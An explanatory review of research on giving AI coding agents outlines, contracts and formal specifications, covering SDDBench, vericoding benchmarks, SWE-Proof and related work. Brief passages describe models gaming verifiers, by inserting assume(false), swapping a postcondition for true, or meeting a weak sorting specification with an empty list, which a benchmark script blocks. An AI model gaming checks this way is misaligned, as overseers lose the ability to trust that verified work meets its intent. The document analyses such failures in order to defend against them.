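To test their idea, Golatkar and colleagues derived specifications from finished programs, hid each program, and had an agent rebuild it from a task description and one specification. The table illustrates the kinds of specification with the lending library.

| Specification | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Task only | A description of the package and its public functions |
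| Concrete behaviours | EARS sentences such as: WHEN the library holds 5 copies and lends 2, it SHALL return True |
| Behavioural tests | Executable tests of the same behaviours |
| Design document | Prose about components, data and error handling |
| Function stubs | Files, types and signatures with short descriptions |
| Local contracts | Stubs with conditions on each function |
| Global invariants | Local contracts with rules that span several functions |

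The first three rows describe only behaviour from the outside, and the other four also describe structure. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2. They rebuilt programs from three benchmarks:

- 35 problems from SlopCodeBench, which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SlopCodeBench* to study how agents' code deteriorates as they extend it
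- 13 public Python libraries with changed names, a set called SDDBench
- 20 programs from ProgramBench, where, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProgramBench*, the agent gets a working program that it can run but not read

Structural specifications raised the average share of tests passed from 71.7% to 89.2% on SlopCodeBench and from 29.0% to 74.2% on SDDBench. Behavioural specifications added at most 9.4 percentage points. Function stubs without contracts reached 66.4% on SDDBench, so file layouts and signatures probably account for most of the gain there. Across all three benchmarks, the best structural specifications left 21.0% of tests failing, compared with 40.7% for the best behavioural ones.

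A program that passes 89% of its tests may still be unusable, and Golatkar and colleagues don't report how many programs passed all their tests. The share of programs that pass every test can be far lower. When Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models extend their own code in stages, the best one, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

Longer design documents scored lower than the code-like outlines. On nine of the projects, the team added data models, the sequence of operations, the file layout and notes on each file to a prose description, which made the input four to seven times as long. Scores rose from 61% to 71% on SlopCodeBench and from 40.1% to 52.8% on SDDBench, but the best code-like specification still scored higher on the same projects.

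Too much detail in the contracts lowered scores, even when every contract was correct, and smaller models' scores fell more. A model doesn't necessarily use the extra information in a longer prompt to narrow down the right program, although probability theory suggests that correct information should help. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, models similarly met each requirement less often as the list of standing instructions grew. Somebody writing an outline therefore has to judge which decisions matter enough to include, rather than stating all of them.

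### When the agent can run the finished program

ProgramBench allows a harder test of whether structure matters, because the agent can run the original program on any input and so has access to a full specification of its behaviour. Without an outline, the four models passed 64.0% of the tests on average. Local contracts raised this to 70.9% and global invariants to 73.7%.

The team also varied how much the agent could observe. An outline and 20 runs of the original program gave better results than any number of observations without an outline, including 160 examples picked for the agent and unlimited runs. In another trial, the agent received up to three quarters of the test suite, but its programs still failed some tests in the remaining quarter on average.

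An outline might help here in two ways. It limits how the agent can build the program, as the theory assumes, and it directs the agent to behaviour worth investigating. For example, a contract that mentions an unknown title prompts the agent to run the program with one. *SpecFirst* (2026) suggests that this second effect can be useful by itself. In that system, one agent probes the ProgramBench program and writes a specification of its behaviour, then another agent writes the code. The paper reports that this helped across four models, with no outline taken from the source code.

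### Smaller models and tidier code

Smaller models gained the most. With global invariants, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 67% to 90% on SlopCodeBench and from 21.1% to 79.5% on SDDBench. It came within 5.0 and 8.2 points, respectively, of GPT-5.6 Sol's best results, at about a fifteenth and a twenty-sixth of the cost. These costs exclude writing the specification, which would be the largest expense if an engineer did it.

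The outlines also spread the code's complexity more evenly. Orlanski and colleagues measure this with erosion. They score each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total score that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths scores 200, and ten 25-line functions with 4 paths each have a combined score of 200, so a program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

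Compared with the task description alone, function stubs lowered erosion from 0.66 to 0.56 on SlopCodeBench and from 0.41 to 0.24 on SDDBench, while behavioural specifications raised it to as much as 0.73 and 0.43. Some of the improvement from stubs is almost automatic, because an agent that has to fill in many small functions is less able to write one enormous one, but it is still worth having, since no test of the output would produce it. However, the agents rebuilt each program's final version in one go. Orlanski and colleagues found that asking for good code made the first version tidier but didn't slow the decline as agents added features, and outlines might have the same weakness.

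### Who writes the outline

Golatkar and colleagues derived these outlines from finished programs rather than having users write them, so each outline contained decisions that somebody starting a project would still have to make. In the lending library, the fields `_available` and `_on_loan` show that the program should track both counts. The behavioural specifications came from the same programs and had a similar advantage, but the different kinds of specification didn't necessarily contain equal amounts of information. They acknowledge that their scores reflect both the information in a specification and the agent's ability to use it.

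On SDDBench, the outlines may also have helped the models remember the original code. The benchmark includes well-known libraries such as Click and xarray, and although the team renamed the packages, the outlines kept the functions' signatures. That could explain part of the 45-point gain. The 17.5-point gain on SlopCodeBench is more convincing because its problems are handwritten and its tests check only each program's external behavior.

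In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had to maintain the outline itself. It worked on the 20 ProgramBench tasks for eight rounds, with or without an outline, and learned after each round which new tests it had failed. With an outline, it ran the original program 32% fewer times and wrote tidier code, but the final error rates were similar. Ready-made outlines had much stronger results, which suggests that a large part of their benefit comes from good decisions that somebody has to put into the outline.

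How long that would take a person is unknown. Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that it may take as long as programming. Her example is Symphony, a tool for managing coding agents that OpenAI published with a specification that was supposed to let any agent rebuild it. The specification contains database fields, formulas and pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as the program. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after she had them fixed, it still made no progress on a trivial task. This was one attempt in a less common language, but her point about effort doesn't depend on it, because a text precise enough to determine a program has to contain the program's decisions in some form.

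This is partly true of skeleton coding, since the user writes something close to code from the start. The user saves work only by leaving out the function bodies, and how much depends on how many contracts they must write. When only a quarter, half or three quarters of the functions had contracts, scores rose as that share increased. A user could therefore start with a partial outline, but would lose some of the benefit.

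The contracts in the experiments were also only instructions to the agent. No verifier checked whether the finished functions met them, so the predicted savings from checking functions separately remain untested. A type checker can check the finished code against the signatures, and a programmer could enforce the first condition on `lend` with a run-time assertion in a line or two. But a guarantee for every title and every number of copies would require a logical contract, like those Ma and colleagues wrote for changes to real projects in SWE-Proof.

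## Full formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and 3D

When a contract can be proved for every input, a person can delegate the proof as well as the code to a model. The person settles the specification, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a verifier accepts or rejects the two together. The person still has to read the specification, but not the code or the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, in *A benchmark for vericoding*.

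### Sorting a list

Dafny is a programming language with contracts and a verifier built in. A specification for sorting a list of whole numbers takes three lines:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

Here `a` is the input, `r` is the result and `|r|` is its length. Each `ensures` line is a postcondition. The first requires the result to be in order, with no number larger than a later one. The second requires the result to be a rearrangement of the input. A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, so [3,1,3] and [1,3,3] are the same multiset and [1,3] is a different one. For the input [3,1,3], only [1,3,3] meets both conditions.

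The model can choose any sorting method. If its program inserts the numbers from `a` one at a time into the right place in `r`, the model must also supply invariants for the loop. In this case, they are that after *k* steps `r` is in order and contains exactly the first *k* numbers of `a`. The verifier checks that the invariants hold at the start, when `r` is empty, that every step preserves them, and that they imply the postconditions once *k* reaches the length of `a`.

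If the person leaves out the second postcondition, the model can answer with a single statement:

```dafny
{ r := []; }
```

If a specification for sorting only requires the output to be in order, Dafny accepts a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. This is also the easiest program to verify, since it needs no loop or invariants. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix the specification, because a list of zeros still passes. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, [1,1,3] still passes for the input [3,1,3]. The specification must also require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

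An example can expose the omission before anyone writes the program. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* that Dafny checks assertions in test code using only a method's contract, not its body. Suppose a test asserts that sorting [7,3,4,6] gives [3,4,6,7]. Dafny reports an error if the contract has only the first postcondition, because an empty list would also satisfy it. If the contract has both, Dafny can prove the assertion, though it may need a hint. Automated measures of specification quality use concrete examples in a similar way.

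### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They drew on older benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and used language models to translate many of the specifications from one language to another.

To verify a program in Dafny, a model mostly adds annotations such as invariants, and an SMT solver does the rest of the proof. Verus works similarly for Rust programs, but Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size, so the model must also handle arithmetic results too large to store. In Lean, the model has to construct the proof itself, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes as a search through proof steps and library theorems.

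For each task, the model received a specification with gaps for the program and the proof. If the verifier rejected the result, the model received the error messages and tried again. It had up to five attempts on most tasks and ten on the hardest set. A script blocked known ways of cheating, such as inserting `assume(false)`, from which a verifier can deduce anything, or replacing a postcondition with `true`.

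| | Specifications | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The success rates cover only the tasks that passed the team's quality checks, and the Lean rates leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Each language also has a different mixture of tasks, so their rates are only roughly comparable. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by using identical contracts for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny and far fewer in Verus.

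In some of the successes in the table, the model met a specification that didn't describe the intended task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of solved tasks by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. They also tried adding an English description to one set of tasks and found no significant improvement.

### How far later models have moved the results

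Newer models have nearly solved at least the better-specified Lean tasks, but much of the gain comes from changes to the test procedure. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a rerun of 423 of these tasks. With the original procedure and no reasoning beforehand, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 scored in 2025. When GPT-5.4 could reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0% with fifty calls. The original Lean scores therefore understated what a model could do with more attempts and better tools.

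*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems in Rust, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt at each task on a 300-problem version, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.0% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.0% and an accepted proof for 14.7%. Proofs looked like the main obstacle in May 2026.

By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026) had translated the specifications and programs of all 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. It could submit each proof up to 40 times and revise it after each rejection, but 71% passed on the first submission. The team also had it write Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which add 527 to 1,777 lines each. It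 proved 49 of them within ten attempts. These reference proofs were already public, so the model may have seen them in training, but nobody had published Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems.

For programs of this size, proofs have become easy to produce, and writing the specification is now the harder part. Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, which verifies customers' code, and they don't yet know how well their results carry over to that code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch. If a model writes them, the empty-list problem returns. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* lists weak or vacuous specifications among the recurring failures of such systems. The pipeline in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore also checks each program that Dafny accepts against the examples in the problem description.

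### The Riemann hypothesis

A good specification lets people rely on far more code than they could ever read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

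The certification took a day because nobody had to follow the argument. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Several independently written proof checkers accepted that file, so it is very unlikely that the proof passed only because of a bug in one of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran separate checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions.

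The remaining task was to check that the code proves the right statement. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis says that every input for which the result is zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. Volunteers put this statement in a file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

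Even a one-sentence statement depends on definitions. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the 17 million lines would prove something about a different function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes proofs in Mathlib that its zeta function has the properties mathematicians expect, such as having the value π²/6 at 2. These theorems help check the definition, just as approved examples help check a contract.

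Ordinary software seldom has a statement like this to check against. Mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and the formal version was in the library before anyone had a proof. The requirements for a new online shop are many separate decisions, some not yet made, and they change while people are building it. Even AWS's set of five rules about orders contained two contradictions and a gap. The shop also has no equivalent of π²/6, a fact that everyone accepts independently of the program.

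### 3DGen

Some software does have a public, widely agreed statement of what it should do. Internet standards, published in documents called RFCs, define the exact layout of the messages that computers exchange. Programs that read these messages, called parsers, are a common source of security holes, because attackers control the input and programmers often translate the standards into C by hand. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which AI agents translate the standard into 3D, the format language from Lahiri's list, and a tool generates the parser from that.

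UDP, a simple protocol for sending data over the internet, makes a convenient example. In 3D, a description of its messages looks roughly like this:

```
typedef struct _UDP {
  UINT16BE SourcePort;
  UINT16BE DestinationPort;
  UINT16BE Length { Length >= 8 };
  UINT16BE Checksum;
  UINT8 Data[:byte-size (Length - 8)];
} UDP;
```

The first four fields are two bytes each and form an eight-byte header. `Length` is the total size of the header and data in bytes, so it must be at least 8, and the data takes up the remaining `Length - 8` bytes.

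An agent could easily misread the standard and take `Length` to mean the data alone. 3DGen looks for such errors with tests derived from the description. It treats the bytes of a message as unknowns, solves for messages that the description accepts or rejects, and checks those results against an outside authority, such as an existing program that reads the format. The existing program would accept a message with five bytes of data and a `Length` of 13, but the mistaken description would reject it because it expects 13 bytes of data. The agent then revises the description, and the cycle repeats until the description passes the tests. If several descriptions seem plausible, the same method can find a message that one accepts and another rejects, much as TiCoder looks for a test that separates candidate programs.

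The tool then produces a parser in C, along with a proof that the code is memory-safe and follows the description. People and models write only the specification, which serves as the parser's source code. 3DGen reports applying the system to 20 internet formats and attributes much of the system's success to the narrowness of 3D, which keeps the agents' output simple enough for automatic analysis.

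The proof shows that the C code matches the 3D description, but only the tests check that description against the standard. If the outside program misreads an unusual message, 3DGen may reproduce the mistake, and for a new format there may be no outside program. The guarantee also covers only the parser, since 3D cannot express what the receiving program should do with a valid message.

### The work left for people

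Formal verification used to require writing much more than the program itself. Faria and colleagues assembled 110 Dafny programs whose 2,505 lines of code needed 1,211 lines of contracts, invariants and hints for the verifier. They removed these annotations and asked models to restore them using only the code, English comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, succeeded on 51% of the programs at the first attempt and on 98.2% after at most eight rounds of repair. Hints for the verifier caused a disproportionate share of the difficulty. Users have no reason to care about these hints, because they don't affect what the contract means.

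The team also built the method into a code editor and tried it with seven students on 42 tasks. They describe the feedback as encouraging, but a trial this small gives little evidence of how much work the tool saves or whether its users notice a wrong contract.

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) describes in more detail the reviewing that remains. Farchi, a researcher at IBM, specified money transfers for an online bank in English with some mathematical notation. The main requirement, an invariant, was that no transfer may change the total amount of money in all accounts. ChatGPT reviewed the specification, drafted proofs and wrote Python code, which Farchi deliberately didn't read. The review helped, for example by pointing out that Farchi's formula added up the accounts' identifiers instead of their balances.

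Later, ChatGPT translated the specification into Z, an older formal notation, and dropped the requirement that the user making a transfer own the account the money came from, though the contract still named that user. The proof did not reveal the omission, because the total stays the same even when one customer empties another's account. Farchi noticed it only when reading the contract.

Another gap remained in the published version. The proof assumes that the source and target are different accounts, but the specification doesn't require this. If a customer transfers money from an account to itself, the formula for the new balances gives that account two different values. A proof checker would have rejected the argument until somebody added the missing condition, but Farchi and ChatGPT checked it only by reading. Nobody ran a verifier on the Python code either. Farchi acknowledges this limit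 and relied on run-time assertions, which held in every run.

In an earlier study, *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026) built a simulation of how knowledge spreads in an organisation. Correcting the program by looking at its results took about six times as long as having the AI review the specification beforehand. However, they tried the review approach second, used it only for the first stage of the simulation and drew on lessons from the earlier attempt, so the comparison heavily favours it. When specifications were longer than a few pages, the AI in both studies sometimes left out parts without saying so.

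### Is a full specification just code?

Gabriella Gonzalez objects that detailed prose specifications take as much work as programming. Her objection should apply even more to formal specifications. A complete contract has to define which results are acceptable for every input, and someone who can write one could perhaps have written the program.

One VeriContest problem fits this description. The task is to reverse the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321, and to return 0 if the answer is too large for 32 bits. The program repeatedly takes the last digit of the input and appends it to the result. As Serbanuta and colleagues present it, the specification is a function that does the same thing, with recursion in place of the loop. Checking it takes about as much skill as checking the program, and a person who misunderstood the task would probably make the same mistake in both.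 Bursuc and colleagues acknowledge that some of their specifications likewise repeat an implementation. The digit-reversal proof still shows that the program handles the limits of 32-bit arithmetic correctly, because the specification calculates with numbers of unlimited size.

Sorting is a counterexample. The same two postconditions cover a ten-line insertion sort and the much longer routines in standard libraries, and neither describes how to sort. Another example, from the vericoding benchmark, is adding two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires a valid list whose value equals the sum of the two input values. It leaves out carrying digits, which is most of what the program has to do. Tasks of this kind were among the hardest in the benchmark, and in 2025 the nine models together solved 48% of them in Dafny and 13% in Lean. A short specification can therefore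 leave a lot of work to the model.

Farchi's bank is another counterexample, but a weaker one. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the code grew from 106 to 265 lines, while the invariant and its proof stayed the same. But the invariant is short partly because it requires so little. Even a bank that refused every transfer would satisfy it. The rest of the specification grew because it had to describe the clock, the list of planned transfers and when each one takes effect.

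The objection seems to hold where the only practical way to describe the right answer is to describe how to compute it. Sorting is not such a case, since people can recognise a sorted list without knowing how to sort. But suppose a shop gives 10% off orders over €100, except on sale items, and free delivery if the discounted total is still above €80. This rule is a small procedure in any notation, so a formal version would be about as long as the code. A second version can still catch mistakes in the first if its author interpreted the rule independently.

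## Formal specifications for real repository issues

The Dafny and Lean benchmarks specify small, self-contained programs. But most programming work changes a few lines of a large codebase, often in response to a problem report, or issue, written in ordinary prose. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues applied formal specifications to this kind of work with SWE-Proof, which supplies a specification, a program and a proof for each of 500 real GitHub issues.

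The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on 12 Python projects. Nearly half of them concern Django, a framework for building websites. An agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It resolves the issue if its change to the code, called a patch, passes a set of hidden tests. The maintainers' patches change a median of seven lines. SWE-Proof covers each issue with three verifiers: Nagini, which checks contracts written in Python; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. It also has a version in EARS sentences, which no verifier can check.

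### From bug report to proof

One of the issues concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When a user draws a histogram as an outline, matplotlib sometimes makes the axes too short and cuts off part of the plot. This happens because it simplifies the outline by dropping some of the points, then calculates the bounds from the remaining ones. For example, if the outline has points at (0,0), (1,5) and (2,1) and matplotlib drops (1,5), the vertical axis ends at 1 instead of 5.

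The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point. In Lean, with simplified names, its main part is:

```lean
(∀ p ∈ points, left ≤ p.1 ∧ p.1 ≤ right ∧ bottom ≤ p.2 ∧ p.2 ≤ top) ∧
(∃ p ∈ points, p.1 = left) ∧ (∃ p ∈ points, p.1 = right) ∧
(∃ p ∈ points, p.2 = bottom) ∧ (∃ p ∈ points, p.2 = top)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and `p.1` and `p.2` are a point's horizontal and vertical positions. The first line requires the box to contain every point, so it rules out the box with a height of 1. But it would allow a box a thousand times too large, which would make the histogram tiny. The other two lines prevent this by requiring each side of the box to touch a point. Another condition lets the function return no box only if there are no points.

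The corrected code still calls the function that simplifies outlines, but makes it keep all the points. SWE-Proof doesn't verify this function because the fix doesn't change it. Instead, it adds an axiom, an assumption that the proof can use without justifying it. The axiom is that the function returns exactly the original points, in order, when it is set to keep them all. The Lean program starts with a box around the first point and expands it whenever a later point lies outside it. The proof shows that, if the axiom is true, the program meets the specification for every list of points.

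The hidden tests can't run a Lean program, so SWE-Proof also includes a Python patch that makes the same change. It also includes a Lean version of the original faulty code, which must fail verification. If it passed, the specification would be too weak to detect the bug.

### Assumptions about unchanged code

A patch may call functions that call many others, and verifying all of them would soon be more than a verifier can handle. Using axioms to state what these functions do avoids this work, but a false axiom could let a wrong program pass, and an axiom that assumed the corrected behaviour would make the proof worthless. SWE-Proof therefore allows axioms only about functions that the fix doesn't change. It also tested the axioms by running those functions on random and specially chosen inputs. None of the 25.7 million results, which include those for a second set of issues, contradicted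 an axiom that SWE-Proof kept.

Across the 500 issues, Nagini needed 264 axioms, Velvet 80 and Lean only 3. Lean needed so few partly because a Lean proof can often cover every way an unchanged function might behave. In one Django issue, deleting an object that nothing else depends on leaves the object's old database identifier in memory. This happens on a fast deletion route, and an unchanged function decides which objects qualify for it. The Lean theorem holds whatever that function decides, so it needs no axiom.

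Velvet's specification for the same issue avoids an axiom in a less satisfying way, by taking the number of deleted rows as an input and leaving out the deletion itself. A specification may therefore have fewer assumptions only because it covers less.

### Checks on each specification

Models wrote the specifications, so Ma and colleagues spent much more computing time trying to refute them than verifying them. Before they admitted an issue, it had to pass several checks:

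- The verifier must accept the correct implementation and reject the faulty one. It must also reject at least 80% of the versions made by changing one small thing in the correct implementation, such as replacing < with >. In practice it rejected about 99%.
- The implementation must agree with the repaired Python code, usually on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
- Other models try to write a wrong program that the verifier accepts, or to find correct behaviour that the specification forbids.
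- Another model compares the implementation with the maintainers' patch step by step.
- A further model looks at what the agent will see and tries to work out the fix from it, because a specification that gives away the answer would spoil the experiment.

An earlier Nagini specification for the Django issue failed one of these checks. It accepted a program that ignored the count returned by the deletion and instead read the count from the database's records. That would take an extra query, which the project's tests forbid. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that no program could read those records. In a later round, models submitted 20 programs designed to break it. Nagini rejected 18 and couldn't process another. The remaining program passed both verification and the hidden tests, so it was another correct solution.

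### Where no proof is possible

The chain from issue to patch has three gaps that a proof cannot close. One is between an axiom and the Python function it describes, because tests can show that the axiom is wrong but cannot prove it right.

The verified program can also differ from the Python patch in ways the proof doesn't cover. In the matplotlib case, the Lean program calculates with exact fractions, while matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded and can include a special value for "not a number". For Lean and Velvet, even the comparison on generated inputs uses a Python translation that a model wrote. Ma and colleagues regard this translation as the weakest part of the guarantee.

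The third gap, between the issue and the specification, matters most for stating intent. The models that wrote the specifications saw the maintainers' patch and the hidden tests as well as the issue, and they used the tests to judge whether a specification was strong enough. In effect, SWE-Proof treats what the maintainers did as the intent, which sometimes differs from the request in the issue.

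For example, one issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes a function that returns a probability threshold above 1 and includes a proposal to cap thresholds at 1. The maintainers instead replaced that threshold with infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity, so a patch that follows the proposal would fail. The specification has to mention infinity, so an agent that receives it learns something it couldn't have learned from the issue. Depending on the verifier, between 11 and 37 specifications openly reveal more than the issue does.

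Such mismatches are fairly common in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that one of its models often failed to resolve. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests cover all three bugs that the original patch fixed, but the description mentions only one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the benchmark "flawed".

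### How Claude Opus 4.8 performed

Ma and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 4.8. The absolute scores are probably out of date, since there are newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which proved all the VeriContest theorems. The table shows the share of the 500 issues whose fixes passed the hidden tests and the share whose fixes also passed a stricter check. Figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verifiers.

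| What the agent worked from | Passed the tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| Its own formal specification | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof) |
| Its own EARS requirements | 84.2% | 57.2% (audit) |
| A supplied formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof) |
| Supplied EARS requirements | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, another model looks for an input on which the agent's patch behaves wrongly. Its finding counts only if a new test fails with the agent's patch and passes with the maintainers' patch. The audit lowered the unaided agent's score from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper describes this as overturning 26.8% of the patches that passed, but 26.8 is the difference in percentage points of all 500 issues. The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 32%. (One passage in the appendix states that nobody ran this audit on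 the unaided agent's patches. The results table and another part of the appendix contradict it, so it is probably left over from an earlier draft.)

Some of the 134 patches may not be wrong. If an issue leaves a case unspecified, a patch can handle it sensibly but differently from the maintainers' patch, and a test of that case would meet both conditions. The audit is supposed to discard tests of behaviour that the task doesn't require, but a model has to judge what the task requires. The audit may also have missed some errors, because it only searches for them.

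Supplying a specification raised the score on the hidden tests by about ten points. Part of the gain came from showing the agent where to make the change. Given only the functions and files to edit, the agent resolved 88.2% of the issues in the main results, or an average of 92.3% over four runs in the appendix. Describing the behaviour therefore added between four and seven points. For fixes spanning more than one file, knowing the location accounted for the whole gain.

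These specifications were also better than what a user could be expected to write beforehand, because the people who wrote them had seen the answer. The 95% result shows how much a nearly perfect description helps, not how much an ordinary user would gain from writing one. Even with hindsight, the descriptions were long. The median Lean file has 107 lines, including the implementation, while the patches typically change seven lines.

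### Why the agent's own specifications didn't help

When the agent had to write its own formal specification, it resolved about as many issues as before, and with Nagini it used more than twice as many input tokens. The specification may have come too late to help. In about three quarters of the Nagini runs, the agent edited the repository before it had a specification that verified. By then it had already decided what the issue meant, and the specification mostly restated that decision. The verifier could find errors in the proof, but it couldn't detect whether the agent had misread the issue.

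In a separate experiment, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program to show that it could be met. Three model judges checked each specification for five properties, and a majority had to accept all five. The specification had to be sound, complete and faithful, its axioms had to be true of the unchanged code, and its precondition could not exclude legitimate inputs.

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
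|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on all five properties | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Failed: true axioms | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Failed: precondition admits legitimate inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Failed: soundness | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Failed: completeness | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Failed: faithfulness | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

Ma and colleagues explain that a real fix often spans several functions, and the agent tends to describe too few of them. A specification can also describe the right function too loosely, as another of their examples shows. A Django form lets users enter a year, month and day separately, and an enormous year such as 1234567821345678 crashes the server. The maintainers' patch returns the text "0-0-0" in this case, which the form then rejects as an invalid date. The agent's specification required either a valid date or an unspecified "fallback". This ruled out the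 crash, but any fallback text would satisfy it. In another run, the agent's patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1", which met a similar specification but failed the hidden tests.

All three judges rejected the specification as unfaithful but accepted it as complete, because the verifier rejected the original, crashing code. Under the definition of completeness used here, the specification should also have been judged incomplete, since it accepts a wrong version of the function it describes. If the judges were often this lenient about completeness, the table understates how many specifications were incomplete and counts those failures under faithfulness.

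The judges had also seen the maintainers' patch and the names of the hidden tests, which the agent had not. The issue, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes only the crash and never mentions "0-0-0". Some of the failures therefore reflect choices the agent could not have known about. In this case, a user could have settled the matter by answering one question about what the form should return.

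### Bad specifications and unresolved issues

Specifications for unresolved issues failed this examination more often. When the agent wrote both a specification and a patch, judges who hadn't seen the patch rejected 92.3% of specifications for unresolved issues and 50.5% for resolved ones.

With Nagini, an accepted specification was a good sign that the patch worked, but a rejected one seems to be only weak evidence that it failed. The share of issues that remained unresolved was 2.1% with an accepted specification and 22.3% with a rejected one, so nearly four in five patches with a rejected specification still passed the tests.

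These figures don't show that bad specifications cause bad patches. The agent did no worse when it wrote a specification than when it wrote none, and it usually wrote the patch first. Misreading the issue could make both the specification and the patch wrong, and the agent probably misreads harder issues more often. Ma and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain the link, partly because the judges rejected so many specifications for issues that the agent resolved. Their argument doesn't rule out misreading as a common cause.

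### The comparison with EARS

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The agent passed the tests most often (97.8%) when given EARS requirements, but only 80.0% of its patches passed the stricter audit. When the agent was given formal specifications, its score fell only from 95.1% on the tests to 94.2% in the audit.

However, the stricter checks differed between formal specifications and EARS. A patch made with a formal specification needed a verified counterpart in Nagini, Velvet or Lean, and a majority of three model judges had to agree that the two matched, which they almost always did. According to the appendix, no formal submission accepted by a verifier went through the audit that the EARS patches faced. The 14-point difference therefore can't show that formal specifications produce better patches.

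The Django deletion issue suggests what kind of error an audit might find. Under the EARS requirements, the code must clear the object's identifier only after the deletion, so that a failed deletion doesn't leave an existing object without one. The Velvet and Lean specifications don't include this order, so a patch that cleared the identifier too early could still have a verified counterpart. An auditor could expose the error by making a deletion fail.

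The number of such errors an audit would count depends on its standard, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, the auditor looks for differences from the maintainers' patch, but in the appendix it looks for violations of the formal specification. Patches with a verified counterpart should do better under the second standard, because a verifier has already checked that counterpart against a formal specification.

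It is fairer to compare the EARS patches with the unaided agent's patches, because both went through the audit. Supplying EARS requirements raised the share of issues whose patches survived the audit from 58.2% to 80.0%. Among patches that passed the tests, it lowered the share that the audit overturned from about 32% to 18%. A precise description therefore helped considerably, even though no program could check the code against it. This contradicts the paper's claim that structured prose brings none of the improvement that a formal specification does. The patches written from formal specifications have not been audited, so it is unknown whether they would do better than 80.0%.

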